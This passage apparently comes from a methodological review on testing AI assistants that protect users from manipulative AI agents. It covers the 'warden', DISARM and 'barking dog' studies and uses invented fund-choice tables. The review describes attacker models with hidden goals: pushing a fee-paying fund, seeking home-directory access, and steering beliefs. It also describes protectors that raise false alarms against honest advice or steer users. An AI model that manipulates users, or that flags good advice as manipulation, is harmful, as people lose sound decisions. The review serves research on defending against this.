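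Another way to find out what a defence does by itself is to measure belief between the defence and the attack. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) did this with 679 students in a repeat of the first inoculation experiment, from 1961. Some students read weak arguments against a widely held belief, along with rebuttals. Others read only arguments in favour of the belief, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated the belief on a 15-point scale, and two to seven days later they read a strong attack on it. Before the attack, belief was highest in the supporting-arguments group, at 13.4, and lowest in the rebuttal group, at 12.9. But the attack lowered belief by 2.4 points in the supporting-arguments group, 2.2 in the control group and only 1.4 in the rebuttal group.

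The supporting arguments had raised belief slightly without making it more resistant to attack. If Fransen and colleagues had measured belief only at the end, they could not have distinguished this direct effect from resistance. Their method suits a defence that comes well before the attack. When an assistant comments during the attack, researchers cannot measure belief between the two, so they need a separate group of users who are not attacked.

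### When "no attacker" means silence or a benign agent

A researcher can remove the attacker by having nobody discuss the funds with the user, or by replacing the attacker with a benign agent. The same formulas apply in both cases, but the results mean different things.

If the no-attack condition is silence, P(0,0) is the true attacker-free baseline, and the assistant's effect without an attack is its effect on people thinking alone. But many protectors only comment on conversations. If there is no conversation, or only one about travel, a well-designed monitor will send no messages and so have little or no effect, however strongly its messages influence people when it does send them.

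Suppose the assistant in world 2 spoke only during attacks. Unattacked users would then choose X, Y and Z in the baseline shares. The whole 45-point effect on Y would count as interaction and look like pure defence, even though 60 percent of attacked users would buy Y, compared with 30 percent of users choosing alone. A small effect without an attack is therefore reassuring only if the assistant says much the same things with and without one. Researchers could arrange this by showing unattacked users the messages that attacked users received, but they would be warning people about a manipulator who doesn't exist and would have to explain this afterwards. Either way, they should also compare attacked users with the baseline, as the recovery measure does.

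A benign agent gives the monitor something to read and makes it possible to test whether the monitor spoils honest advice. But P(0,0) now describes people who have talked to an adviser, and the assistant's effect includes its reaction to that adviser. For example, an assistant that objects to whatever the other party recommends would push users away from Y when a benign agent recommends Y, and away from X when an attacker recommends X. Its effects on Y would probably have opposite signs in the two conditions, even though it favors neither fund.

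An experiment can include both versions. Testing three partner conditions (no conversation partner, a benign one or an attacker), each with and without the assistant, takes six groups. Among users without the assistant, comparing those who have a benign partner with those who have none would show how much the benign partner steers people. Among users with no partner, comparing those with and without the assistant would show how much the assistant influences people thinking alone, provided that it speaks.

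### The human study in *LLM Wardens*

Wachowiak and colleagues ran an experiment with 120 participants aged 18 to 68. They randomly chose which participants had access to private advice from the warden. Each participant went through four scenarios in random order, two with an attacker and two with a benign agent. The attacker and the warden were both Google models, and the warden was the weaker one. The researchers instructed it to speak only when it had evidence of manipulation and to include one concrete action in each warning.

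In one scenario, participants chose between two job candidates, and the attacker promoted the weaker one. In another, a coding agent helped them set up a website, and the attacker tried to get access to their whole home directory. In a third, they chose a bold or a safe strategy for a board meeting, and the attacker argued for the bold one although the data favoured the safe one. In the investment scenario, they chose one of three funds to maximise their returns, and the attacker pushed a poorer fund that paid it a high fee. Conversations lasted 9 to 11 turns.

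The attacker succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent with it. With a benign agent, the warden lowered participants' rate of right decisions by an average of 8.6 points.

| Scenario | Change in attacker success with the warden | What the warden did when the agent was benign |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | −45 points | Fewer participants chose the best fund |
| File access | −39 points | Participants granted less access, often offering particular files instead |
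| Board pitch | −38 points | More participants chose the better strategy |
| Hiring | −19 points (not significant) | Fewer participants hired the stronger candidate |

The hiring result had a p-value just under 0.10, in a test that looked only for a reduction. Each scenario had only about 30 attacked participants with the warden and 30 without, so the estimates are rough. Chance could account for the gap between 19 and 45 points, so the results don't establish that the warden works less well for hiring. In half of the attacks, the attacker also received the participant's personality scores and answers about their knowledge, but this made no significant difference in any scenario. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

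The warden clearly helps users who meet an attacker, but whether it helps overall depends on how common attackers are. If preventing one successful attack counts as much as losing one right decision, the warden does more good than harm only when attackers take part in more than about one conversation in five. This calculation is crude, because handing over a home directory is far worse than sharing two files when a folder would have been more convenient. But the losses fall on everyone who talks to an honest agent, which should be most people outside an experiment.

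The benign conversations also contain signs of the warden's own influence. In the investment scenario, the warden strengthened some participants' existing interest in limiting their worst possible loss. It also suggested that the benign agents' focus on expected returns, the probability-weighted average payoff, might be manipulation. The participants' stated goal was to maximise returns, so the warden was drawing them away from that goal and from good advice about how to reach it.

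However, the warden didn't consistently oppose the best fund. Wachowiak and colleagues quote a message in which it endorsed the calculations of a participant under attack, which favoured a fund called Anchor. In a conversation with a benign agent, the warden treated the agent's repeated mentions of Anchor as a sign of steering. It may have been inclined to object to whatever the other party recommended, like the imagined assistant above. Two selected excerpts can't show how common this was.

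In the board pitch, participants with a benign agent chose the better strategy more often when they had the warden. They weren't under attack, so unless the difference was chance, it came from the warden's influence and not from any defence. The result is good for these participants, and a measure of attacker success would have missed it. It is less clear why it happened. One of the warden's false alarms accused a benign agent of steering a participant away from the bold strategy, which would tend to push her toward that strategy, the worse choice.

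### Why the two success rates don't form an interaction

The warden lowered attacker success, the share of people who chose the attacker's option, by 35.0 points. It lowered benign-agent success, the share who chose correctly, by 8.6 points. An interaction compares effects on a single outcome, so the 26.4-point difference between these two effects is not an interaction.

The hiring scenario had two candidates, so when the warden lowered the share of attacked participants who hired the weaker one by 19 points, it raised the share who hired the stronger one by 19. Suppose that when the agent was benign, the warden lowered the share who hired the stronger candidate by 12 points (an invented number). Its effects on hiring the stronger candidate are then +19 and −12, and the interaction is the difference between them, 31 points. Subtracting one reduction from the other would wrongly give 7, because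 the two reductions are in hiring different candidates.

Researchers can't apply this correction to every scenario. The investment task had three funds, so the attacker's success rate doesn't show which of the other two funds participants bought when they resisted. In the file scenario, the attacker and the benign agent asked for different things. Participants who had become reluctant to grant any access would lower both success rates, so the two reductions may reflect the same caution.

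Comparing the reductions is useful for checking whether the warden undermines attackers more than it undermines honest agents. It seems to, and Wachowiak and colleagues found a significant difference of this kind in their simulations. But the comparison doesn't show how the warden changes what people choose.

Researchers can fix this by recording which option each participant chose and reporting every option's share in each group, as in the world 2 table. For the investment task, the table would have a row for each of the four groups and a column for each fund, and the formulas would apply to each column. If the warden were steering people to one fund, that fund's share would be higher with the warden than without it, whether the agent was an attacker or benign. Researchers should also note which option each warning favoured, because a warden that supports Anchor in some conversations and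 questions it in others could strongly influence participants without changing Anchor's overall share.

The file scenario would need to offer the same options in both conditions, for instance no access, selected files, the project folder or the whole home directory. Participants suggested some of the intermediate options themselves. The other three scenarios may not need new data. Wachowiak and colleagues calculated success from each participant's final decision, so they presumably have the choices on record and could reanalyse them.

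### Suspicion carried from one scenario to the next

Each participant had four conversations, and a warning in one could affect the next. Wachowiak and colleagues included benign agents partly to keep people from assuming that every AI was manipulative. But a participant just warned by the warden about a deceitful broker may well be wary of the coding agent that follows, even if the warden gives no warning about it.

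Random order doesn't solve this. It keeps any scenario from always coming last, but participants without the warden heard no warnings and had less reason to become suspicious, so carried-over suspicion is still part of the difference between the groups. With two attackers and two benign agents in random order, two thirds of the benign conversations come after at least one attack. If earlier warnings lowered benign-agent success by 13 points in those conversations and the warden did no harm in the rest, the average reduction would be close to the study's 8.6 points. The warden's false alarms make it unlikely that carry-over explains the whole reduction, but the average can't show how much it explains.

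Carry-over could also inflate the warden's success. Half of the attacks were a participant's second, and some people may have resisted because of what the warden had told them during the first. False alarms might reduce that success by teaching participants to ignore the warden.

Fransen and colleagues faced a similar problem with the 1961 experiment, which had put the same people through several treatments. They gave each student only one treatment and discarded the data of 207 people who had taken part more than once. A study of protectors could likewise give each participant one conversation, but it would need many more people. An easier check is to analyse only each participant's first conversation. The warden study has 120 of these, or about 30 for each combination of agent and warden. That is enough to detect a large carry-over effect, but it leaves only seven or eight per scenario.

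## Varying what the assistant recommends

An assistant can change which fund people buy without anyone adopting its view. In world 2, fund Y gained whenever the assistant was present, with or without an attacker. But Y might be the cautious choice, and hearing about manipulators might make people cautious whichever fund the assistant preferred. The most direct test is to change the assistant's preference and keep everything else the same.

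A researcher randomly gives each user an assistant that favours Y or one that favours Z. Both assistants warn about the attacker in the same words and work from the same fact sheet, and the attacker pushes X in both groups. The *substitution effect* is the difference in purchases of Y:

substitution effect = P(choose Y when the assistant favours Y) − P(choose Y when the assistant favours Z)

A user who has gone back to judging for herself would buy the same fund whichever one the assistant favours. The table adds invented results for an assistant that favours Z.

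| World | Assistant favours | Fund X (attacker's) | Fund Y | Fund Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Y | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| World 1 | Z | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| World 2 | Y | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| World 2 | Z | 25% | 18% | 57% |

The substitution effect is 2 points in world 1 and 42 points in world 2, although attacker success is 25 percent throughout. In world 2, at least 42 of every 100 users would buy Y if the assistant favoured Y and a different fund if it favoured Z. When the assistant favours Y, all of these users are resisters, so they make up at least 42 of the 75 resisters per 100 users, or 56 percent. Calculating this minimum does not require an attacker-free baseline.

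Recovery can be high even when the assistant replaces users' judgment. In world 2, recovery is 22 percent when the assistant favours Y but 73 percent when it favours Z, because most users would have chosen Z on their own. A researcher who tested only an assistant that favoured Z would conclude that it mostly restores users' judgment, when they actually choose whichever fund it favours.

Like recovery, the substitution effect can miss individual changes that cancel out. For example, it is zero if 20 users in 100 follow the assistant's recommendation and another 20 do the opposite. A clearly negative effect would mean that more users react against the recommendation than follow it.

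Holding the attack constant is also hard when the attacker is a language model, because it responds to whatever the user brings up. A user whose assistant favours Y will probably ask about Y, and the attacker will then criticise Y. Researchers can keep the attacker's goal and instructions the same and accept any difference in its replies as an effect of the assistant's preference. To remove that effect, they would need an attacker with a fixed script.

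### Why the task needs at least three options

With only two options, a user who rejects X has to choose the fund that the assistant favours, as in the hiring scenario in the warden study. The researcher also can't assign the assistant a different preference, because an assistant that warned users about the attacker and then recommended the attacker's fund would make no sense.

In one item in the study of the barking dog, the chatbot promoted one of two named options. Participants took the promoted option only 29.3 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any of the study's five manipulative tactics. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that naming both options may have made the steering easier to scrutinise. But anyone who rejected the promoted option and still made a choice had to take the other one, so their choices can't show whether a protector influenced what they chose instead.

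If users have a third option, the researcher can vary the assistant's recommendation while keeping it opposed to the attacker's in every group. The same is possible with beliefs on a numerical scale. If the attacker pushes users toward 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, one assistant can argue for 20 and another for 40, and the researcher can compare their users' final beliefs.

### Why the other options should be about equally good

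Suppose Y is much better than Z, but the reasons are easy to overlook. An assistant that favours Y will point them out, and users who find them convincing will buy Y. An assistant that favours Z will omit them, so fewer users will notice them. The substitution effect would be large even if every user were responding to good evidence. If Y is obviously better, the test can instead miss users' deference. Nearly everyone will buy Y whichever product the assistant favours, so the effect will be close to zero even among people who would defer on a closer decision.

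The options shouldn't be identical either, because then users would have no reason to prefer one, and taking the assistant's suggestion would be as sensible as choosing at random. It is better if the options differ in features that people value differently. For example, Y might have lower fees and Z steadier returns. A pilot test could check that people choosing without the assistant split between them.

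Even so, a user who finds the two funds about equally good loses little by letting the assistant choose. The test may therefore overstate how much the same user would defer if one fund were clearly worse. To find out, researchers have to observe what users do when the assistant is wrong.

### An AI with a ranking assigned in advance

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) used much of this design, though without an attacker. They asked 240 American adults with stock-market experience to rank three real but unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Each company had a card with market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. Participants then talked to GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six possible rankings and presented it as its own judgment. The researchers instructed it to use only figures and arguments from the cards. After the conversation,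 participants ranked the companies again.

The software assigned the AI's ranking by cycling through all six rankings as participants arrived, so each came up ten times in each of the study's four groups of 60. The assignment was therefore not random. However, it did not depend on the participant's own ranking, and participants could not know which ranking came next, so it is hard to see how the procedure could have biased the result.

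Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moves from one to the other. For three companies, the distance is always 0, 2 or 4. If the AI ranks them A, B, C and a participant ranks them B, A, C, her ranking is a distance of 2 from the AI's ranking. If she then adopts the AI's ranking, she has moved 2 toward it.

The four groups differed in how the AI adapted to the participant. In two groups, it tied its arguments to the participant's circumstances, such as occupation, income and values. Participants in those groups moved 1.48 toward the AI's ranking on average, compared with 0.98 in the other two. Participants had started about 2.65 away from that ranking, so they covered more than half the distance with tailored arguments and a little over a third without them. Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality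 had no clear effect on how far participants moved.

The movement of 0.98 is good evidence that participants followed the AI's position, even though no group ranked the companies twice without talking to an AI to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Any ranking is 2.67 away, on average, from the six possible rankings when each occurs equally often, so people who changed their minds for their own reasons would have come no closer, on average, to the ranking the AI happened to have.

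The additional effect of tailoring is less certain. It appeared in the rankings but not when participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. On that measure, the AI's top company gained about 27 points relative to its bottom company, with or without tailoring.

Participants noticed some of the influence. Those who heard tailored arguments rated the AI's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the others, so they were more aware of it than Nave's description of cognitive surrender suggests. But they didn't rate the AI as clearly more correct or trustworthy. People who started further from the AI's ranking thought its advice was less correct, but they moved about as large a share of the way toward it as people who started closer.

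How well this result applies to a protector is uncertain. The study's AI was there only to advocate, following a fixed sequence of six persuasive steps, and the screen showed its ranking next to the participant's. An assistant that mentions a preference in passing would probably move people less. One that had just exposed a manipulator might move them more, but the study had no group that could test this. The decisions were also hypothetical, with no money at stake.

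### A companion that gives in or holds out

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, studied a conversation with three parties. One AI agent tried to persuade people in Japan to eat regular or balanced meals. In most conditions a second agent, named Yuu, took part as a fellow target of the persuasion. The 480 participants were divided equally among four conditions:

| Condition | Yuu's response to the persuader | Casual chat with Yuu beforehand |
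|---|---|---|
| Control | Yuu absent | No |
| Persuaded, with chat | Sceptical at first, agrees in the third of five turns | Yes |
| Unpersuaded, with chat | Sceptical throughout | Yes |
| Persuaded, no chat | Sceptical at first, agrees in the third of five turns | No |

Before the conversation, participants reported their eating habits on a 5-point scale. Afterwards they reported, on a similar scale, how they would like to eat, and Sasaki and Inaba treated the difference as attitude change. Attitude change was 0.625 points greater in the group whose Yuu gave in, and 0.358 points greater in the control group, than in the group whose Yuu held out.

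Based on those two figures, the group that chatted with a persuaded Yuu scored about 0.27 points higher than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that a sceptical companion reduces persuasion is therefore stronger than the evidence that a compliant one increases it, despite the paper's title. The ratings for each turn do suggest that people followed Yuu both when it was sceptical and when it agreed. Their acceptance of the persuader's message was lower than the control group's while Yuu was sceptical, and rose sharply in the turn when Yuu agreed.

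A sceptical Yuu would look like a successful protector if the persuader were an attacker. Yuu reduced the persuader's influence without warning anyone about manipulation, possibly just by being unconvinced. This is a reason to be careful about crediting a real protector's success to its warnings.

But the experiment can't show whether participants copied Yuu's attitude or found Yuu's objections convincing, because Yuu both declined to agree and raised questions and counterarguments. The persuader also replied to what Yuu said, so the persuasion varied between conditions. Yuu could only accept or resist the message, which leaves the same ambiguity as a choice between two funds. No condition had Yuu resist without a chat beforehand, so it is unclear whether the chat made Yuu's scepticism more influential. Participants met Yuu as a peer, and they might respond differently to an assistant that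 claims to protect them.

### Protectors that make mistakes

When a protector is wrong, following it and judging well lead to different answers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an early experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. They recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it.

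ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other 2. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. Belief in the 4 true headlines that it called false was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw its assessments than among people who saw only the headlines. Its uncertainty also affected belief, which rose by 9.12 points for the 2 false headlines it was unsure about.

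Overall, ChatGPT's assessments did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, whereas human-written fact checks improved it by about 18 points. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of these data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 percent, barely better than chance, if "unsure" counts as a wrong answer. Participants sometimes followed its assessments but had no easy way to know how accurate they were.

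The comparison is sound for those 4 headlines, because both groups judged the same ones. But ChatGPT's weaknesses determined which headlines it got wrong. If true headlines that a model misjudges also look doubtful to people, belief in them may have been unusually easy to weaken. A stronger test would show everyone the same headline and randomly assign each person a verdict of "true" or "false". Participants in DeVerna and colleagues' study could also only answer yes or no, and nobody tried to persuade them of the opposite view.

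A later study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), suggests that the problem was not limited to an old model. In the study, 705 Americans checked headlines with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. They rated their trust in each headline, questioned the chatbot about it and then rated their trust again. Trust changed significantly even when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive. These participants had a conversation with the checker and served as their own comparison, so the study is not an exact replication.

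He and colleagues also varied the chatbot's politics by restricting its sources to left-leaning or right-leaning outlets and instructing it to take the corresponding view. In their first experiment, 412 people used both versions in random order. In the second, people chose which version to use. Correct verdicts shifted trust in the right direction even when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's, and perceived political agreement made no difference to how well the chatbot reduced trust in false headlines. Apparently, people don't need to think an assistant shares their politics before they follow it. However, varying the assistant's political slant is different from varying its verdict.

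*Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026) tested a protector that intervenes while people are still listening. Participants wore a smartwatch that vibrated and briefly displayed a correction when someone in a video made a false claim. The researchers controlled the watch's responses, which let them choose its mistakes. According to the MIT Media Lab, they fixed its accuracy at 87.5 percent and had it make one or two errors in each video. All 34 participants watched videos with and without the watch.

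The watch improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones and led them to check more claims. But they relied on it too much when it flagged a true claim or failed to flag a false one. In the second case the watch did nothing, but a user who learns that her protector flags falsehoods may take its silence as approval, so the assistant can replace her judgment without recommending anything. The study had only 34 participants and a handful of errors, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Unlike a manipulator in a conversation, the videos also didn't respond to the participant.

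Experimenters can make the protector give wrong advice to test whether users catch its errors, or assign it a preference to test whether users follow it when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. Either test must include an attacker to show how people behave after the protector has warned them about someone.

### The ethics of a misleading protector

Each of these designs can require researchers to mislead people through a tool that is supposed to protect them. The harm depends on what the assistant gets wrong. If Y and Z are about equally good, an assistant that recommends either can stick to true statements about them, and people are deceived only about where its preference came from. In Rahman and colleagues' study, which was of this kind, the AI had to remind participants periodically that the decision was theirs. Afterwards, the researchers told them that its ranking had been set in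 advance and let them withdraw their data.

Planting false information is harder to justify. Gupta and colleagues review evidence that a false claim can keep influencing people's reasoning even after they learn and remember that it was wrong, so telling participants the truth at the end may not undo the harm. The risk also depends on the subject. In the example that introduces the watch, it corrects someone who has told a person with a nut allergy that chocolate bars contain no nuts. A deliberate error about that could injure someone, whereas an error about film trivia would probably do no lasting damage.

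Skipping such tests also carries a risk. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a monitor that comments on another system's messages as a second layer of persuasion, which could steer users if someone with different interests controlled it. They want independent auditors to examine these monitors as well as the chatbots they watch. An auditor would need to know how far users follow a monitor's preference, and it is better to learn this from a hypothetical choice of funds than after people have invested their savings.

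Researchers can avoid most of the deception by varying only which true consideration the assistant stresses. One group's assistant might stress fees, where Y does better, and the other group's might stress steady returns, where Z does better. Both facts are on everyone's sheet, so a user who weighs the whole sheet for herself should choose the same fund in either group. This is milder than an outright recommendation and may have a smaller effect, though the tailored arguments in Rahman and colleagues' study suggest that emphasis alone can matter. A difference between the groups would also be harder to interpret, because some users may have overlooked the fees until the assistant mentioned them. Researchers could reduce that problem by checking before the conversation that each user understands both facts.

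## Separating the warning from the advice

A protector's message can warn about the attacker, argue against fund X and express a preference for fund Y. If the user then avoids X, any of these could be the reason. Giving different users assistants with different preferences shows whether the preference influences their choices, but not whether it was needed to protect them. If a warning alone protects users just as well, the assistant has no reason to tell them what to buy. Researchers can test how much each part contributes by comparing messages that contain more or less of the assistant's own view.

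### A ladder of interventions

The table lists six kinds of message, ordered by roughly how much they convey of what the assistant thinks about the decision.

| Step | Example | What the user learns of the assistant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | "This adviser may be manipulating you." | Nothing about the funds |
| Named tactic | "The deadline is a way of rushing you." | One argument for X is unsound |
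| Disclosed incentive | "The adviser earns a commission on X." | Which fund to be wary of |
| Question to the user | "What would X's fees cost you over ten years?" | Which consideration seems important |
| Counterargument | "X's fees would cancel out its higher returns." | Why X seems a poor choice |
| Recommendation | "I would choose Y." | What to buy |

The order is only approximate. The question "What do you want from your savings?" conveys less than the news about the commission, but "Do you really want to pay those fees?" is close to a recommendation.

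In an experiment based on this ladder, every group faces the same attacker. Each group's messages include everything from the previous group's plus one more ingredient, so the difference in results between neighbouring groups is the effect of that ingredient. The invented results below start with the attacker-only group from the fund example and end with world 2.

| Messages contain | Fund X (attacker's) | Fund Y (assistant's) | Fund Z |
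|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (attacker only) | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Alert | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| + tactic | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| + incentive | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| + question | 29% | 28% | 43% |
| + counterargument | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| + recommendation | 25% | 60% | 15% |

The complete message lowers X by 40 points, 35 of them by the time the assistant has disclosed the commission. The recommendation lowers X by 2 more points but raises Y by 27, and almost all of that gain comes from Z. Recovery is 78 percent with the first three ingredients and 22 percent with all six. A designer who saw these results would leave out the recommendation.

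The groups have to be alike in other respects. The extra time it takes to read a longer message might make people more careful, so the shorter messages may need neutral padding. The researcher also has to check what the assistant wrote, because a language model told only to warn may also give advice.

The order in which the researcher adds the ingredients can also matter. Someone who already knows about the commission may learn little from the name of a tactic, so naming the tactic would seem less important if the researcher added it later. A factorial design avoids this problem by varying the ingredients independently, but it needs many more groups.

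### Why protection by an alert does not exclude substitution

If users resist the attacker after an alert that contains no recommendation, they can't have been following one. This makes substitution less likely, but users can still pick up the assistant's view in other ways.

Users may infer the advice from the warning. If the only choices are funds X and Y, a warning about the seller of X amounts to advice to buy Y. A belief scale has the same problem because a rating can move in only two directions. A user who learns that the attacker wants her rating to go up may lower it to compensate, without assessing any of the arguments.

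The assistant can also express a preference by choosing what to flag. Suppose one adviser uses a false deadline to sell X, another uses the same false deadline to sell Y, and the assistant warns only about the first. Every alert is true and none mentions Y, but users will probably buy more of Y. A researcher can detect this bias only by comparing the alerts with the messages the assistant let pass.

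Finally, a user may accept the alert itself without checking it, and so adopt the assistant's judgment of the speaker, though not of the funds. Researchers could test for this by attaching some alerts at random to honest messages. A user who treats an alert as a reason to look again should usually find nothing wrong and keep using the good advice, while one who defers to the assistant would reject the advice.

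### DISARM's disclosures

Smith and colleagues' study of DISARM is the best test so far of the lower steps. Each of the 488 participants chose a question to ask a chatbot and sent it seven to ten messages. The chatbot tried to move them toward a belief that served a harmful hidden goal. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. A randomly chosen 238 participants saw DISARM's disclosures, and the other 250 did not.

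Before each reply, the chatbot made a plan that could include one of 17 tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and one hidden incentive. DISARM took its labels from this plan, so they matched what the attacker meant to do, and DISARM did not have to detect the manipulation. This let the researchers test disclosure without detection errors, but a protector in ordinary use would have no access to the plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model label the manipulation from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so even people find this manipulation hard to classify.

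Participants saw no disclosures until the chatbot's third reply. A notice then told them that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that contained a tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, a sentence on how it might affect the participant and the incentive it might serve. DISARM did not suggest replies or tell participants what to do.

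On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' beliefs shifted 15.30 points toward the attacker's goal without the disclosures and 3.30 points with them, a 78 percent reduction. The effect did not detectably differ among the eight topics. Participants who received the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's good intentions less (3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02), rated its advice as more biased and were less inclined to act on it.

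Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups, 11.15 points without the disclosures and 10.73 with them. This doesn't help much in deciding whether DISARM restored people's judgment, since a person can feel as sure of a view she adopted from someone else as of one she worked out herself.

The belief result is good evidence that people can resist a manipulator without an assistant telling them what to believe instead. It makes the plainest form of substitution unlikely, but participants still had some clues about what DISARM's designers would think. The disclosed incentive showed them which way the chatbot was pushing, and the belief scale had only one opposite direction. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation at any time, and they saw it in full when the conversation ended, before they rated their belief again. The summary ended with a note on what a healthier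 version of the assistant would have done, which for some topics may come close to a counterargument.

Smith and colleagues tested the tags, the explanations and the summary together, and acknowledge that they can't tell which of them caused the effect. A follow-up could give one group only the tags, a second the tags and the tactics, and a third the tags, the tactics and the incentives. If the tags alone produced most of the effect, the clues in the other parts would matter much less.

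### Ratings that might have risen without an attack

Both groups in the DISARM study met the attacker, so the study did not measure how ratings would have changed without one. This matters because the system selected the topics with the lowest initial ratings. Participants rated eight statements for how true they were and how confident they felt, then picked one of the two to four low-rated topics the system offered. Their average belief in the statement they picked was about 36 or 37 out of 100.

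Because of regression to the mean, statements chosen for their low ratings tend to be rated higher the second time, even if nobody has talked to a chatbot. A statement is more likely to be among the lowest-rated of the eight if a passing mood or a careless movement of the slider made its rating too low, and the same error is unlikely to happen again.

Let *d* be the average change in ratings without an attack. The share of the attacker's effect that DISARM removed is then:

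reduction = 1 − (3.30 − *d*) ÷ (15.30 − *d*)

The reported 78 percent reduction assumes that *d* is zero. If ratings would have risen by 3 points anyway (an invented number), the attacker moved people by 12.30 points without DISARM and 0.30 with it, a reduction of 98 percent. If they would have risen by 5, the reduction would be 117 percent, meaning participants with DISARM ended up with lower ratings than they would have had on their own. That would suggest that the disclosures had pushed them away from the attacker's position instead of just shielding them. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points, the reduction would be 69 percent.

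The 12-point difference between the groups is the same in every case, because random assignment gives both groups the same average drift. DISARM clearly weakened the attacker's influence, but it is unknown how close it brought people to their unaided judgment. Measuring that would require a group without an attacker. This group would have to get its topics by the same procedure, or its drift would be different.

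*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives some idea of how large the drift can be. It tested whether talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, and included only people who rated their theory at 50 or more out of 100, so regression to the mean would lower the ratings. In a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, belief fell by 1.4 points. If ratings in the DISARM study would have drifted up by as much, the reduction would be 86 percent. But picking from the lowest of eight ratings is a different kind of selection and could cause a larger drift.

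The confidence ratings have the same weakness, because the system also chose topics with low confidence ratings. Some of the 11-point rise in both groups might have happened without the conversation.

### Warnings with a question attached

The barking dog that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested combines three steps of the ladder: an alert, a named tactic and a question. One group of participants could dismiss the question, while another had to type an answer before continuing, though any text was accepted.

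Two more groups had no warnings during the conversation but read a briefing about five manipulative patterns beforehand. One of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Researchers call this approach *prebunking*. Each of the five groups had 30 people. The table shows how often people in each group went along with the chatbot's steering and how many of its manipulative messages they flagged.

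| Group | Went along | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning, question optional | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning, answer required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with optional questions differed significantly from the unprotected group in how often it went along. The 9.3-point difference between the two warning groups could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that making people write an answer makes the warning less effective. The study also didn't isolate the effect of the question, because both groups received one. A group that heard only the bark would show whether the tactic and the question add anything.

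The groups did not differ significantly in flagging, and their later ratings of how much manipulation they had encountered were also similar. However, participants may have seen no point in flagging a message the dog had already barked at, so flagging is a doubtful measure of recognition in the groups with warnings.

What people chose instead of the chatbot's suggestion matters more for substitution, but in eight of the ten choices they could only accept or decline the suggestion. For example, the chatbot might bring up a topic the participant had never mentioned and ask whether to include it. Declining removes the suggestion but doesn't show what the participant wanted instead.

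The other two choices were between named alternatives. In one, the chatbot warmly described a hotel that had worse reviews and a higher price than the other hotel. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13 percent of the group with optional questions. Nearly all the others presumably chose the better hotel, but they could have done so either by comparing the two or by simply avoiding whatever the protector warned about. Participants could look up the hotels, which were real, through links to Google, so a record of who followed the links would help distinguish these explanations. Adding a third hotel would help even more, because participants who avoided the one they were warned about would still have to choose between the other two.

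Across all groups, participants left the last choice in a task unanswered 54 times out of 300, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted these as not going along. If the missing answers were spread evenly, they lowered each group's rate of going along by at most 3.6 points and hardly affected the differences between groups. But people who faced repeated warnings may have been more likely to tire and stop. Each group had 300 choices in total, so every three extra missing answers could make a group look up to one point more resistant.

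The dog also made enough mistakes for a rough version of the random-alert test. In the group with optional questions, it barked at an average of about four messages per person that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative, nearly a third of all its barks. Human coders checked a sample of such messages and found manipulation in only 2 percent of them, so most of these barks were probably false alarms. Participants' choices after a false alarm could show whether they looked at the message or just obeyed the bark. The comparison would be imperfect because the classifier's mistakes were not random, and the dog may have barked at messages that also looked suspicious to people.

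### Warnings and advice in the warden's messages

The warden's advice more than halved attacker success in the human study by Wachowiak and colleagues, but they leave open how. They name three possible influences: the warden's presence, its alerts regardless of what they say, and its specific advice. In separate comparisons, a silent warden would show the effect of presence, fixed alerts would show what a warning adds, and full messages would show what the advice adds.

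Wachowiak and colleagues made part of this comparison in simulations, with language models playing the users. Some wardens could write full messages, while others could send only a fixed warning. The researchers take the results as a sign that the specific content of the advice matters, and want further studies with people to confirm it.

The comparison between a fixed warning and a full message skips most of the steps in between. A full message can name a tactic, reveal an incentive, make an argument and recommend an action, so its advantage over a fixed warning could come from any of these. The simulated users might have been responding to better reasons, if the advantage came from the arguments, or just doing as they were told, if it came from the recommended action.

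Language models may also be unusually likely to do so, since developers train them to follow instructions. When Wachowiak and colleagues compared simulated and human users in the four scenarios of their human study, no single model predicted people's choices well. Each model's choices varied too little across repeated runs. An average over several models came closer, but many differences remained.

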